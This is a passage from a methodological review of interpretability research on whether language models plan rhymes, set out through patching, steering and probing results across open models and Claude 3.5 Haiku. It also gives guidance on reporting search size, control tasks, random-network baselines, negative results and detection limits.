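These figures come from patching all layers at once. In the ten models not shown, patching the line break never produced the new rhyme more than 7% of the time. The paper claims that only Gemma 3 27B has a confidence interval excluding zero, but its table gives intervals of 3% to 14% for three Qwen3 models. Those few rhymes probably occurred by chance. In the smallest Qwen3 model, for instance, patching the line break produced the new rhyme in 7% of completions, and patching the last word did so in only 1%. The main result still holds, since 67% is far higher than any of these rates.

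In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of patching the last word drops sharply around layer 30, just as the effect of patching the line break rises. Patching the line break at the best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a wide confidence interval (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui traced the transfer of information from the last word to the line break to five attention heads. When only these heads could carry information about the new word, the model still switched rhymes 57% of the time.

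Maar and colleagues had also identified Gemma 3 27B, by steering, so two teams using different methods agree on that model. The result for Gemma 2 9B comes from Maar and colleagues alone, because Ma and Rui did not test it.

Size alone can't explain which models have an active site, since Gemma 2 9B has one and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Tokenization can't fully explain it either. Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama models combine them into one, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and have no active site.

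### Repeating the position test on small models

Jacopin's September 2026 preprint, *Planning or Improvisation?*, came closest to repeating the original intervention. He divided the Haiku result into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim could also be true of an improvising model, if the intervention only made a word more likely just before the model wrote it. The evidence for planning therefore comes from the other two claims.

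Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public cross-layer transcoders. His main experiment covers five pairs of model and transcoder. Two of the pairs were tested with two rhymes each, which makes seven combinations in total. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the last rhyming word. He suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different one, trying this at each position in turn and at eight strengths.

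In six of the seven combinations, the intervention worked only at the final token of the prompt, and in the seventh only at the token before it. In two of the seven, the injected word's probability rose to 48% and 85%, enough to change what the model wrote. In the others it stayed below 1%. Jacopin also reanalyzed 444 earlier trials, each pairing a prompt with an injected rhyme, on two of the models. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of these trials, and the effect was always strongest at the final token. Intervening at line breaks had no detectable effect.

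The 247 results are very consistent, but they are weak evidence about planning. When Jacopin injected random features, they also made their own words more likely mainly when injected at the final token. An intervention there has the most direct path to the next word, so the location of the peak is not very informative. However, the rhyme features had a much larger effect than the random ones in the two combinations that changed the text.

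A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore repeated the test with prompts that stopped at the line break before the last line, so the model had to write the whole line. In one set of trials on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." The intervention clearly affected the start of the line, but not the rhyme.

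In those trials, lines ended in the injected rhyme 38 times, compared with 21 without the intervention. But a line also counted as a success if it ended in the injected word itself. When Jacopin left out those lines, the counts were 23 and 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. Under stricter rules, the intervention reduced the number of new rhymes. No rule gave convincing evidence of planning, and Jacopin discloses that he chose the extra rules after seeing the data.

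All these tests could have failed because Jacopin had injected the wrong features. Patching avoids that problem because it copies activations that the model produced. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. At the line break after that word, he copied the activations from one poem into the other at every layer, then had the model write the fourth line. The rhyme changed to that of the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. Chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12), and Jacopin calculates that the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

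Ma and Rui found a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B with a similar test, so patching can detect an active site when there is one. That makes Jacopin's result more convincing, but only for Gemma 2 2B. He did not run the patching test on Llama 3.2 1B, which rhymed too rarely on these poems, or on the Qwen3 models.

### Strength, choice of features and other differences

According to Jacopin, the Haiku paper gives neither a steering strength nor a baseline probability for its position test, so anyone repeating the test has to guess how large the original change was. In his experiments, the best strength varied from 1 to 25 across combinations. For one Qwen3 combination, the effect weakened steadily as the strength increased, so a researcher who tried only a high strength would have missed most of it.

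The choice of feature mattered even more. In another Qwen3 combination, injecting the top feature for a rhyme made the target word 3.5 times as likely. Injecting the feature closest to the target word instead made it 33,860 times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.9% because it had started near zero. With a different rhyme, the more general rhyme feature worked better. A study that used one hand-picked feature could therefore have reported a very different ratio depending on which feature it used, which is why Jacopin recommends reporting the probabilities themselves.

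He also found an error in his earlier work. His code had passed activations from the wrong point in the layer to the transcoder's encoder, so rhyme features appeared active at the final token. With the correct input, their activations were exactly zero. He found the error by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the MLP's real output. The intervention results had looked fine because they depend on the decoder, which the error did not affect, so every transcoder study should include this reconstruction check.

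Jacopin calls his study a stress test, not a faithful reproduction, and describes two main limits. His models are far smaller than Haiku, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 according to his paper, which gives no source for Haiku's size. He also found features differently from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced a word the model had written back to the features that caused it. Jacopin instead searched the decoders for features that make rhyming words more likely. His search favours features that produce a word immediately and could miss a plan stored in some other form.

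This choice can strongly affect the results. Maar and colleagues calculated steering vectors from activations on the last word of the first line, and applying them at that position changed the rhyme in every model they tested. Jacopin's injected features, by contrast, had almost no effect at any position before the end of the prompt.

Jacopin says that no software can draw the kind of attribution graphs used for Haiku for his transcoders on consumer hardware, but this may already be possible on larger machines. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* draws such graphs for models with published transcoders. Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability research, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that the program also supports cross-layer transcoders, and released some for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma. Another team could therefore try the original method of finding features on Jacopin's models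 without Anthropic's help.

### What the open models can say about Haiku

Ma and Rui tested 14 open models, and 13 had no active site at the line break, although most of them responded strongly to patching at the last word. A language model can evidently rhyme well without storing a plan at the line break, so other models may not work like Haiku, even if a probe can decode the coming rhyme at that position.

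The positive results make the Haiku claim more plausible. Patching and steering revealed an active site at the line break in Gemma 3 27B without using a transcoder, so there is less reason to suspect that Anthropic's transcoder created the effect in Haiku. The results don't confirm the claim, because the two models may work differently. In particular, nobody has shown that Gemma selects a single word at the line break as reliably as Haiku appeared to in the test with 25 poems.

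The negative results can't refute the claim either, because they concern other networks. They would count for more if the site appeared in a regular pattern, for instance in every model above a certain size, because researchers could then predict whether Haiku should have one. So far, a model's size and family do not reliably predict the result.

Testing a closed model's result on an open model changes several things at once. Jacopin changed the model, the transcoder and the way of finding features, so any of these changes could explain why he didn't find a plan. Hanna and Ameisen also changed the type of transcoder. By contrast, the researchers who reanalyzed the Othello network could change the probe while keeping the weights fixed, which let them trace the disagreement to the labels.

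### Materials that would help without the weights

Companies have commercial and security reasons to keep weights private. Several smaller releases would still let outsiders check parts of the claim.

| Material | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Steering strengths, baseline probabilities and the numbers behind the position graph | Whether their interventions are comparable in size |
| All completed lines from the 25 poems and the scoring rule | The 70% figure, including whether "hare" counted as "rabbit" |
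| Every poem investigated, marked by whether planned-word features were found | Whether some types of poem or rhyme account for the missing half |
| Recorded activations at the last word and line break for many couplets | Whether a probe can read the planned word or only its sound, and how far it exceeds a floor |
| The same analysis by Anthropic on an open model, with its transcoder | Whether the results differ because of the model or the method |
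| A service that patches Haiku's activations on submitted prompts and returns only the text | Whether the line break in Haiku is a causally active site |

The first three would take Anthropic very little work, since its researchers must have had most of this information when they wrote the paper. They would make the published result easier to interpret, but they would not test it on new poems. Recorded activations would allow new probes but no interventions. Probes alone aren't enough, because in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, rhyme information is readable at the line break but has almost no effect on what the models write.

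Applying Anthropic's full method to Gemma 3 27B would be especially useful because two teams have already found an active site there with simpler methods. If the transcoder had features for planned words at the same position, outsiders could check them on public weights. If it had none, that would suggest that a transcoder can miss a real plan, which is one of the explanations Lindsey and colleagues gave for the poems without planned-word features. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have already worked together to replicate and extend the graph method, according to Neuronpedia.

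Only a test on Haiku can settle the claim about Haiku, but outsiders would not need the weights for it. Anthropic could run Ma and Rui's five pairs of prompts on the model and publish the completions, or let other researchers submit their own pairs. Patching needs no transcoder, features or steering strength, leaving few settings to dispute. A rate close to Gemma 3 27B's 67% would support the claim that the line break controls Haiku's rhyme. A rate near zero would suggest that Haiku can follow a word injected at the line break but does not normally rely on that position to choose its rhyme.

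## Reporting how many probes, layers and settings were tried

Researchers have few settings to adjust when they patch one rhyme into another poem, but most probe results come from a search. Researchers train probes on several layers, with different settings and sometimes different ways of labelling the data, then publish the probe that scored best. If they don't say how many they tried, readers can't tell how much of the score comes from the network and how much from picking the luckiest result.

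### The best of 120 probes

Suppose a team wants to know whether a network that plays a board game has already planned its move after next. They train linear probes to predict the direction of that move, which they can label as up or down the board, as forwards or backwards for the player whose turn it is, or as the same as or opposite to the previous move. They train one probe for each combination of 8 layers, 5 penalties on large weights and 3 label schemes, which makes 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 probes. They test each probe on 200 positions with both labels equally common. Suppose also that the network has planned nothing, so every probe has an expected accuracy of 50%.

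A single probe's accuracy then averages 0.50, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035. The highest of 120 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.57 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe should score about 0.50 + 2.57 × 0.035 ≈ 0.59, or 118 right answers out of 200. A reader who saw only that probe would calculate a 0.7% chance of doing this well by guessing, but the chance that at least one of 120 probes does so is about 55%.

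The number of test items matters more than the number of probes. Ten times as many probes would raise the expected best score only to about 0.62, while ten times as many test items would reduce it to 0.53. Luck can't explain the 99.6% accuracy of the Othello probe for "mine" and "theirs", or the 92% for the third move in chess. It is a bigger concern for marginal results, such as the chess probe's low accuracy for the seventh move.

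### Similar probes and neighbouring positions

Real probes are not independent, because two probes on neighbouring layers, or with slightly different penalties, tend to get the same positions right. If all 120 gave identical answers, the expected score of the best would stay at 0.50. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − r), because chance variation shared by all the probes doesn't affect which one scores highest. With r = 0.75, the best probe should score about 0.545. For 200 independent positions, 0.59 is therefore close to the worst case.

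Chance scores vary more when many positions come from the same game. Suppose the 200 positions come from 10 games, 20 from each. Consecutive positions look alike and often have the same label, so a probe that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. The variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between right answers within a game. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 10.5, and the 200 positions estimate accuracy only as precisely as about 19 independent ones would. The standard error rises from 0.035 to about 0.115, and the best of 120 guessing probes could score nearly 0.8.

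### Choosing on some games and testing on others

A team can avoid nearly all of this inflation with a procedure that takes little extra work:

1. Divide the data into training, selection and test parts by whole game or episode, so that no game contributes to two parts.
2. Train every probe on the training part, and use the selection part to choose the layer, penalty and label scheme.
3. Score the chosen probe once on the test part, and publish that score as the main result.
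4. Publish the score for every layer as well.
5. State how many configurations the search covered, over what ranges and at what computing cost, including attempts that the team abandoned.

In the example, the winning probe would score about 0.59 on the selection part but 0.50 on average on the test part, because its higher score was due to chance. The split works only if the team uses the test part once. If they see a disappointing score, change the probe and test again, they are using the test part for selection too.

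Reporting the score for every layer helps readers judge whether the best score is a fluke. In most networks, each layer changes the activations by a limited amount, so a real signal should usually appear in neighbouring layers too. A high score is suspicious if the layers on either side score at chance.

Another option is to keep a single test set and demand stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the best of 120 probes would need about 62% accuracy on 200 positions. A probe with a true accuracy of 58% would pass only about one time in eight. If a single chosen probe is tested on 200 fresh positions, it needs only 113 right answers to meet the usual threshold, and the same 58% probe would pass about 70% of the time. Fresh positions are easy to get in games because the network can play more of them.

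### Expected performance for a given search budget

In 2019, language researchers studied a related problem in comparisons between models, where a team that tunes its own model more than its rival's can make its own look better. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected validation performance, which is the score that the best of n trials would reach on average on the selection data. Suppose a team has run B trials with randomly drawn settings and sorted the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The estimate is

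Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

where the bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n random draws from the B scores. With three trials that scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the weights for n = 2 are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the estimate is 0.744. A curve of these estimates for increasing n shows how much searching a score requires, and it needs no extra training runs.

Dodge and colleagues used such curves to compare logistic regression with a neural network for classifying film reviews. Logistic regression was expected to do better when fewer than ten trials were run, but worse with more. They also estimated that matching one published question-answering score would take an average of 55 random trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. The original paper did not mention any such search. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference, 74% gave the best settings, but only 10%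 gave the number of trials and 8% the range searched.

The curve does not remove the inflation in the 120-probe example, because it describes scores on the selection data, including any gains from luck. It also assumes that settings are drawn at random, so it doesn't suit a team that adjusts them by hand after each result.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that the formula underestimates the expected best score because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. In the example above, averaging the better score over the three pairs of different trials gives 0.767 instead of the formula's 0.744. In one of their simulations, the bias made the worse of two models look better. They also tested confidence intervals made by resampling the trials, which other researchers had used for the expected best score. The 95% intervals contained the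 true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) later introduced confidence bands with exact coverage even for small numbers of trials, and found advantages in plotting the median instead of the mean.

The field has adopted the request for disclosure more readily than the curve. The Association for Computational Linguistics checklist, reprinted in *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023), covers the number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each setting, the method of choosing settings and details of the data splits. The version in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) also includes the number of search trials. For results, the reprinted checklist covers summary statistics such as the mean and variance. It has no questions about probes or interventions, so a probing paper could describe how the language model was trained and omit the search over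 probes.

Readers also have to trust the number a team reports. Dodge and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal to record results in a time-stamped document throughout a project, which would make failed attempts harder to forget.

### Control tasks

If the search includes different types of probe, the most powerful type may score highest because the probe itself learns the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

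| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A team choosing by accuracy would pick the probe with 1,000 hidden units for a gain of 0.1 percentage points, although that probe can memorise almost any labelling. Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which layer looked better. In the language model ELMo, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4).

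Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks as a baseline for probes in their 2026 survey, and write that high selectivity shows that a representation genuinely encodes the property. This is too strong, because a probe could be highly selective for whether an Othello square is empty even if the network had computed nothing, since that follows directly from the list of moves. A planning claim needs both a control task, to measure how much a probe can memorise, and a floor like Garg's, to measure how easily simple features predict the target.

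*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks. Its new type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, made it look like the worst probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned whether the control score measures only the probe. Activations that identify each word clearly make the random tags easier to memorise, so the control score also depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang had suggested the same explanation for the lower selectivity on ELMo's first layer.

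A newer version of the control is better suited to games. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a model's internal state from one step of a chain of reasoning will succeed in a patching test. States from early steps succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting which step a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same step and trained the probes again. At the layers in the main text, all 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A game study could likewise shuffle labels among positions with the same move number.

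### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on a neural network. The researchers gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They tested whether the activations correlated with the reviewers' opinions, layer by layer and in many directions. Some correlations were nominally significant, as expected when about 5% of such tests succeed by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations.

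A correction is not enough when random networks preserve real information from the input. The researchers trained probes for the reviewers' opinions on the trained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The researchers note that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word vectors that enter the network.

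They repeated the test with the small language model Pythia-160m, using probes for the coordinates of places. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and they explained 38% after passing through random layers. The trained network's final layers did clearly better, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The test itself is simple. If k out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

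p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. With only one, as in the original chess study, it is 0.5, although the gap in that study is so wide that it hardly needs a test.

Searching over many probes can increase the number of random networks needed. With 120 probes, a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.0004, and so at least 2,399 random networks. Running the whole search on each random network and comparing only the best score from each network takes much less computation. Twenty random networks are then enough. This requires 2,400 probes, which is feasible if they are linear. This method also accounts for most of the correlation between probes, because the search uses the same layers, penalties and test positions for every random network.

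### How much circuits vary

Interpretability researchers also search for circuits, subsets of a network's connections that account for a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examined how much these circuits depend on the data and settings. They used three small language models and three standard tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

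When they resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 14. The average was higher for new datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Changing the settings had a larger effect in some cases. In one model, they tried seven versions of the search method and compared each circuit with the most typical one. For a task in which the model completes a range of years, the lowest overlap was 0.086, which means that circuits with 10 and 28 connections shared only 3. This slightly overstates the difference, because circuits of those sizes cannot overlap by more than 0.36. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, so neither was clearly better.

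In a task about who receives an object, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between circuits of 9 and 6 connections that had one in common. Those circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained the model well. The verb task was more stable, with no overlap below 0.53.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the variation to the search method and some to the model. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits from their new method for scoring connections overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more. Prompt wording had a stronger effect. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had found that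 paraphrasing had fairly little effect, but they had not paraphrased the verb task. They also compared circuits for whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared those for single prompts.

Wu and colleagues consider another kind of variation, between prompts, mostly harmless. A circuit that works well on average can score very badly on some prompts, because the score is the distance from 1 of the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect. If the circuit's effect is 0.52 and the full model's is 0.50, the score is 0.04. If they are 0.03 and 0.01, the same difference of 0.02 gives a score of 2.

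Both studies concern short language tasks rather than planning, so their figures don't transfer to the chess or Sokoban results. But the finding about templates has a parallel in chess, where the main attention head mattered mostly in one arrangement of squares, so researchers should report results for each type of position as well as the average.

### Searches over interventions

A team testing an intervention can vary at least the layer, the position, the strength and the definition of success. Suppose it tries 8 layers, 8 positions and 5 strengths, or 320 combinations, with 50 trials of each. If the intervention does nothing and the desired outcome occurs by chance 5% of the time, the best combination will still succeed in about 8 of its 50 trials, or 16%. If the team published only that combination, it could report that the intervention had tripled the success rate. Trying a second definition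 of success would double the number of attempts. In Sokoban, the choice of definition alone changed the success rate substantially.

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of how to measure the output, such as by raw scores or probabilities, can change which components appear most important. Méloux and colleagues added noise at nine strengths to the inputs of GPT-2 small and found that the circuit changed with the strength, with overlap varying most at a strength of about 0.2. They recommend reporting results across a range of strengths so that readers can see whether an effect depends on one value.

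As with probes, the remedy is to choose the layer, position, strength and definition on one set of prompts or episodes, then run the chosen intervention once on another set. A control intervention, such as adding a random vector, should go through the same search, because a control tried at only one setting has fewer chances to produce a large effect by luck. The original chess study used an even stricter control, comparing its intervention with one on whichever other square did the most damage in each puzzle.

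Follow-up studies can also serve as the untouched test. The chess researchers picked their main attention head from 360 candidates. Sandmann and colleagues then found that the same head had a large effect on new puzzles, which luck in the original choice can't explain.

### Searches that are too narrow

A small search can miss a real signal. Suppose the network in the example does plan, but only 3 of the 120 combinations of layer, penalty and labels reveal it. A team that tries 10 combinations at random has a 77% chance of missing all three. In practice, searches are seldom random, and a non-random search can be more likely to miss the signal. The first Othello study, for example, missed the linear representation of the board because it tried only one label scheme. Jacopin likewise found that testing one model only at a high steering strength would have missed most of the effect.

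Efforts to keep probes simple can have the same result. Hewitt and Liang reduced the training data so that probes would memorise less. This worked for parts of speech, but in a task about grammatical relations between words, accuracy on the real labels also dropped sharply. A researcher who used only that restricted probe might have concluded that the model represented the relations poorly.

The number of configurations tried matters as much for a failure as for a success. Luck may have raised a successful score if the team tried many configurations, and a team that tried only a few may have failed because it looked in the wrong place. Readers also need to know the ranges, since 120 probes that all use one label scheme cover a narrower range than 30 probes spread across three schemes.

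### A model disclosure for one probe result

The following example uses invented figures for the board-game network.

> The probes predict the direction of the move after next. The search covered 120 linear probes on one trained network: 8 layers, 5 weight penalties from 0.0001 to 1, and 3 label schemes (up/down, forwards/backwards, same/opposite). It took 40 minutes on one graphics card. In an earlier pilot on 50 other games, 12 nonlinear probes did no better. The 1,000 games in the main study were split into 600 for training, with every position used, and 200 each for selection and testing, with one random position used per game. The final probe, chosen by accuracy on the selection games, used layer 5, a penalty of 0.01 and the forwards/backwards labels. It scored 0.73 on the selection games and 0.70 in a single run on the test games (95% interval 0.64 to 0.76). With the same labels and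 each layer's best penalty on the selection games, test accuracy at layers 1 to 8 was 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.60. A predictor that used only the move number and the previous move scored 0.58 on the test games. The same search on 20 networks with random weights gave test scores between 0.47 and 0.61 (p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048). The release includes the network, the probe code, all 120 selection scores and the list of games in each part.

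## Recording negative results

The invented disclosure above mentions 12 nonlinear probes that did no better than the linear ones. This is a negative result, meaning that the test could have supported a claim but did not. Leaving such results out makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and other teams may unknowingly repeat a failed experiment.

### What can fail

| Negative result | What it counts against | Other possible explanations |
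|---|---|---|
| A probe cannot predict future moves | A plan in a form that this probe can read | Wrong labels, too simple a probe, too little data |
| Changing the supposed plan has no effect | The claim that the network uses it | A change of the wrong size, a second copy elsewhere |
| A retrained network never learns to plan | The claim that this training reliably produces planning | A bug, too little training, an unlucky seed |
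| The plan is missing from a layer or position | A claim about where the network stores it | A different form of storage at that point |
| Researchers look for search and do not find it | The claim that the network compares alternatives | A way of comparing them that nobody thought to test |

The missing value estimates in Sokoban belong in the last row, and the inert line break in most open language models belongs in the row above it.

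Probing a network and intervening on it can lead to opposite conclusions. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a language model's answer before the model began writing, and treated the probes' success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with children's stories, giving models the first sentence and asking for a second that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) in every layer but the first. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the output switched to that other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change.

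Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning is unlikely here. They add that the sentences contain little preparation for a particular animal, since "small" and "curious" would suit many. The patching result alone is weaker evidence, because the model can still attend to the story's first sentence while it writes the second and may work out the same animal again from there.

### Not found, too small to matter, and refuted

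A failed test can justify three different conclusions. "Not found by this test" means only that one method, with particular settings, gave no positive result. "Too small to matter" requires the researchers to name the smallest effect they would care about and show that any real effect is probably smaller. "Refuted" requires a claim that predicted a definite result and a test that excluded it.

For this reason, Jacopin changed his wording after reviewers objected. He had concluded in an earlier version of his study that small open models improvise their rhymes. He now writes that he had "not recovered" a plan at the line break, and he describes nothing in the paper as refuted. He classified every active feature at several positions by whether its decoder promoted the coming rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, 0.00% of the active features at line breaks did so, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines,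 and no other model had a clear excess at line breaks either. The weaker wording is still right, because he used one poem for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme, and the count, like his search for features, could miss a plan stored in another form.

A claim's form also affects how easily it can be refuted. A single well-tested counterexample refutes the claim that every model that rhymes well stores its plan at the line break. The claim that a network has a plan somewhere inside it is much harder to refute, because tests cover only the places and forms of plan that researchers thought to check.

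An effect can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. In one Qwen3 model, Jacopin's injection made the target word 3.8 times as likely, but its probability stayed below one in a million, too low to change what the model writes.

### The detection limit

Suppose an intervention fails in all of n independent trials. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

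p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials, all without success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,260 | 0.24% |

The approximation 3/n is close enough for 20 or more trials. The first two rows matter for retraining. If one newly trained network does not plan, up to 95% of such networks might still plan, and even five failures in a row are compatible with planning in almost half of them.

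The upper limit on an effect is higher when the outcome sometimes happens without the intervention. In Jacopin's test, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and in 4 without it. The difference is 0.56 percentage points, with a standard error of √(11 + 4) / 1,260 ≈ 0.31 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.2 points. The test therefore rules out an effect much above one percentage point, whereas zero successes would have put the limit at 0.24%.

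These calculations assume independent trials, but Jacopin's 1,260 lines came from only seven pairings of poems, with 180 lines per pairing. If patching had failed completely in seven independent pairings, it could still work in up to about 35% of others at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35). A record should therefore give the number of poems, games or trained networks as well as the number of trials.

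Before running a test, researchers can calculate the smallest effect it could detect. Jacopin's first steering test at the line break used one poem and 20 lines per condition, which could not have distinguished a success rate near zero from anything below 40%. After a reviewer asked how small an effect the test could detect, Jacopin reran it with 180 to 720 lines per condition, which lowered the detection limit to between 1.3% and 6.1%, depending on the model and transcoder. The highest limit was for Gemma 2 2B with one of its two transcoders, where 21 of 720 lines ended in the target rhyme even without steering. These limits are all far below the 70% reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the test would easily have detected an effect of that size.

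### Positive controls

A low upper bound means little if the test could not have detected the effect. A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, shows how often the test detects it. For example, patching the line break changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma 3 27B. If a test with that success rate fails in all 60 trials on another model, the upper bound on how often that model plans at the line break is 4.9% / 0.67 ≈ 7%. If the test succeeded only 10% of the time on the positive control, the same 60 failures would give a bound of 49%.

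All three controls in Jacopin's patching test are negative controls, which check that nothing changes when nothing should. For example, patching a poem with its own activations changed nothing. He does not report patching the last word of the previous line. That would have been a natural positive control, since Ma and Rui found that it changed the rhyme in most completions from other Gemma models. The patched activations did differ between the two poems, and the new line began with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 without patching. The patch therefore clearly affected the text, but this doesn't show that the same procedure could have changed a rhyme.

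Another useful control tests whether the network can do the task when no planning is needed. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where a model has to anticipate the number 1 to choose "is". The smallest models nearly always wrote "are". When the researchers supplied the verb, these models gave the right number almost every time, even after the wrong verb. The models could therefore do the subtraction but failed to use the answer one word earlier, when choosing the verb.

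A similar test in Spanish was less informative. Models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, and even the best chose "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that required it. Turning off or amplifying the features for the planned noun had little effect, mainly because few such features were active. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 is weak in Spanish. The result doesn't show whether a model with better Spanish would plan the noun.

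### Whether language models prepare for later words

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) provides some of the best-designed negative evidence. It compares two explanations for why probes can often predict words several tokens ahead from a language model's activations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

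Normal training permits pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked that adjustment in "myopic" models, which could still read earlier activations but were never trained to make them more useful for later tokens. The myopia gap, the difference in prediction error between a myopic model and a normal one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

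They first built a task that should require it. The model receives random numbers xₙ and switches zₙ, each 0 or 1, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is on, the answer depends on the sines of the previous ten numbers. A small network can manage this if it computes each sine as the number arrives, before it is needed. With the switch on 30% of the time, the normal model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes also found the sine of the current number in the normal model's first layer. This result is a positive control because it shows that comparing the two models reveals a large gap when preparation is necessary.

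On ordinary text the gap was small. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means the myopic model gives the correct next token a probability about 11% lower on average. It still gets 94% of the benefit of earlier tokens, since (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) ≈ 0.94. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. They found that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started those models from normally pretrained weights, so these results are less direct than the GPT-2 results.

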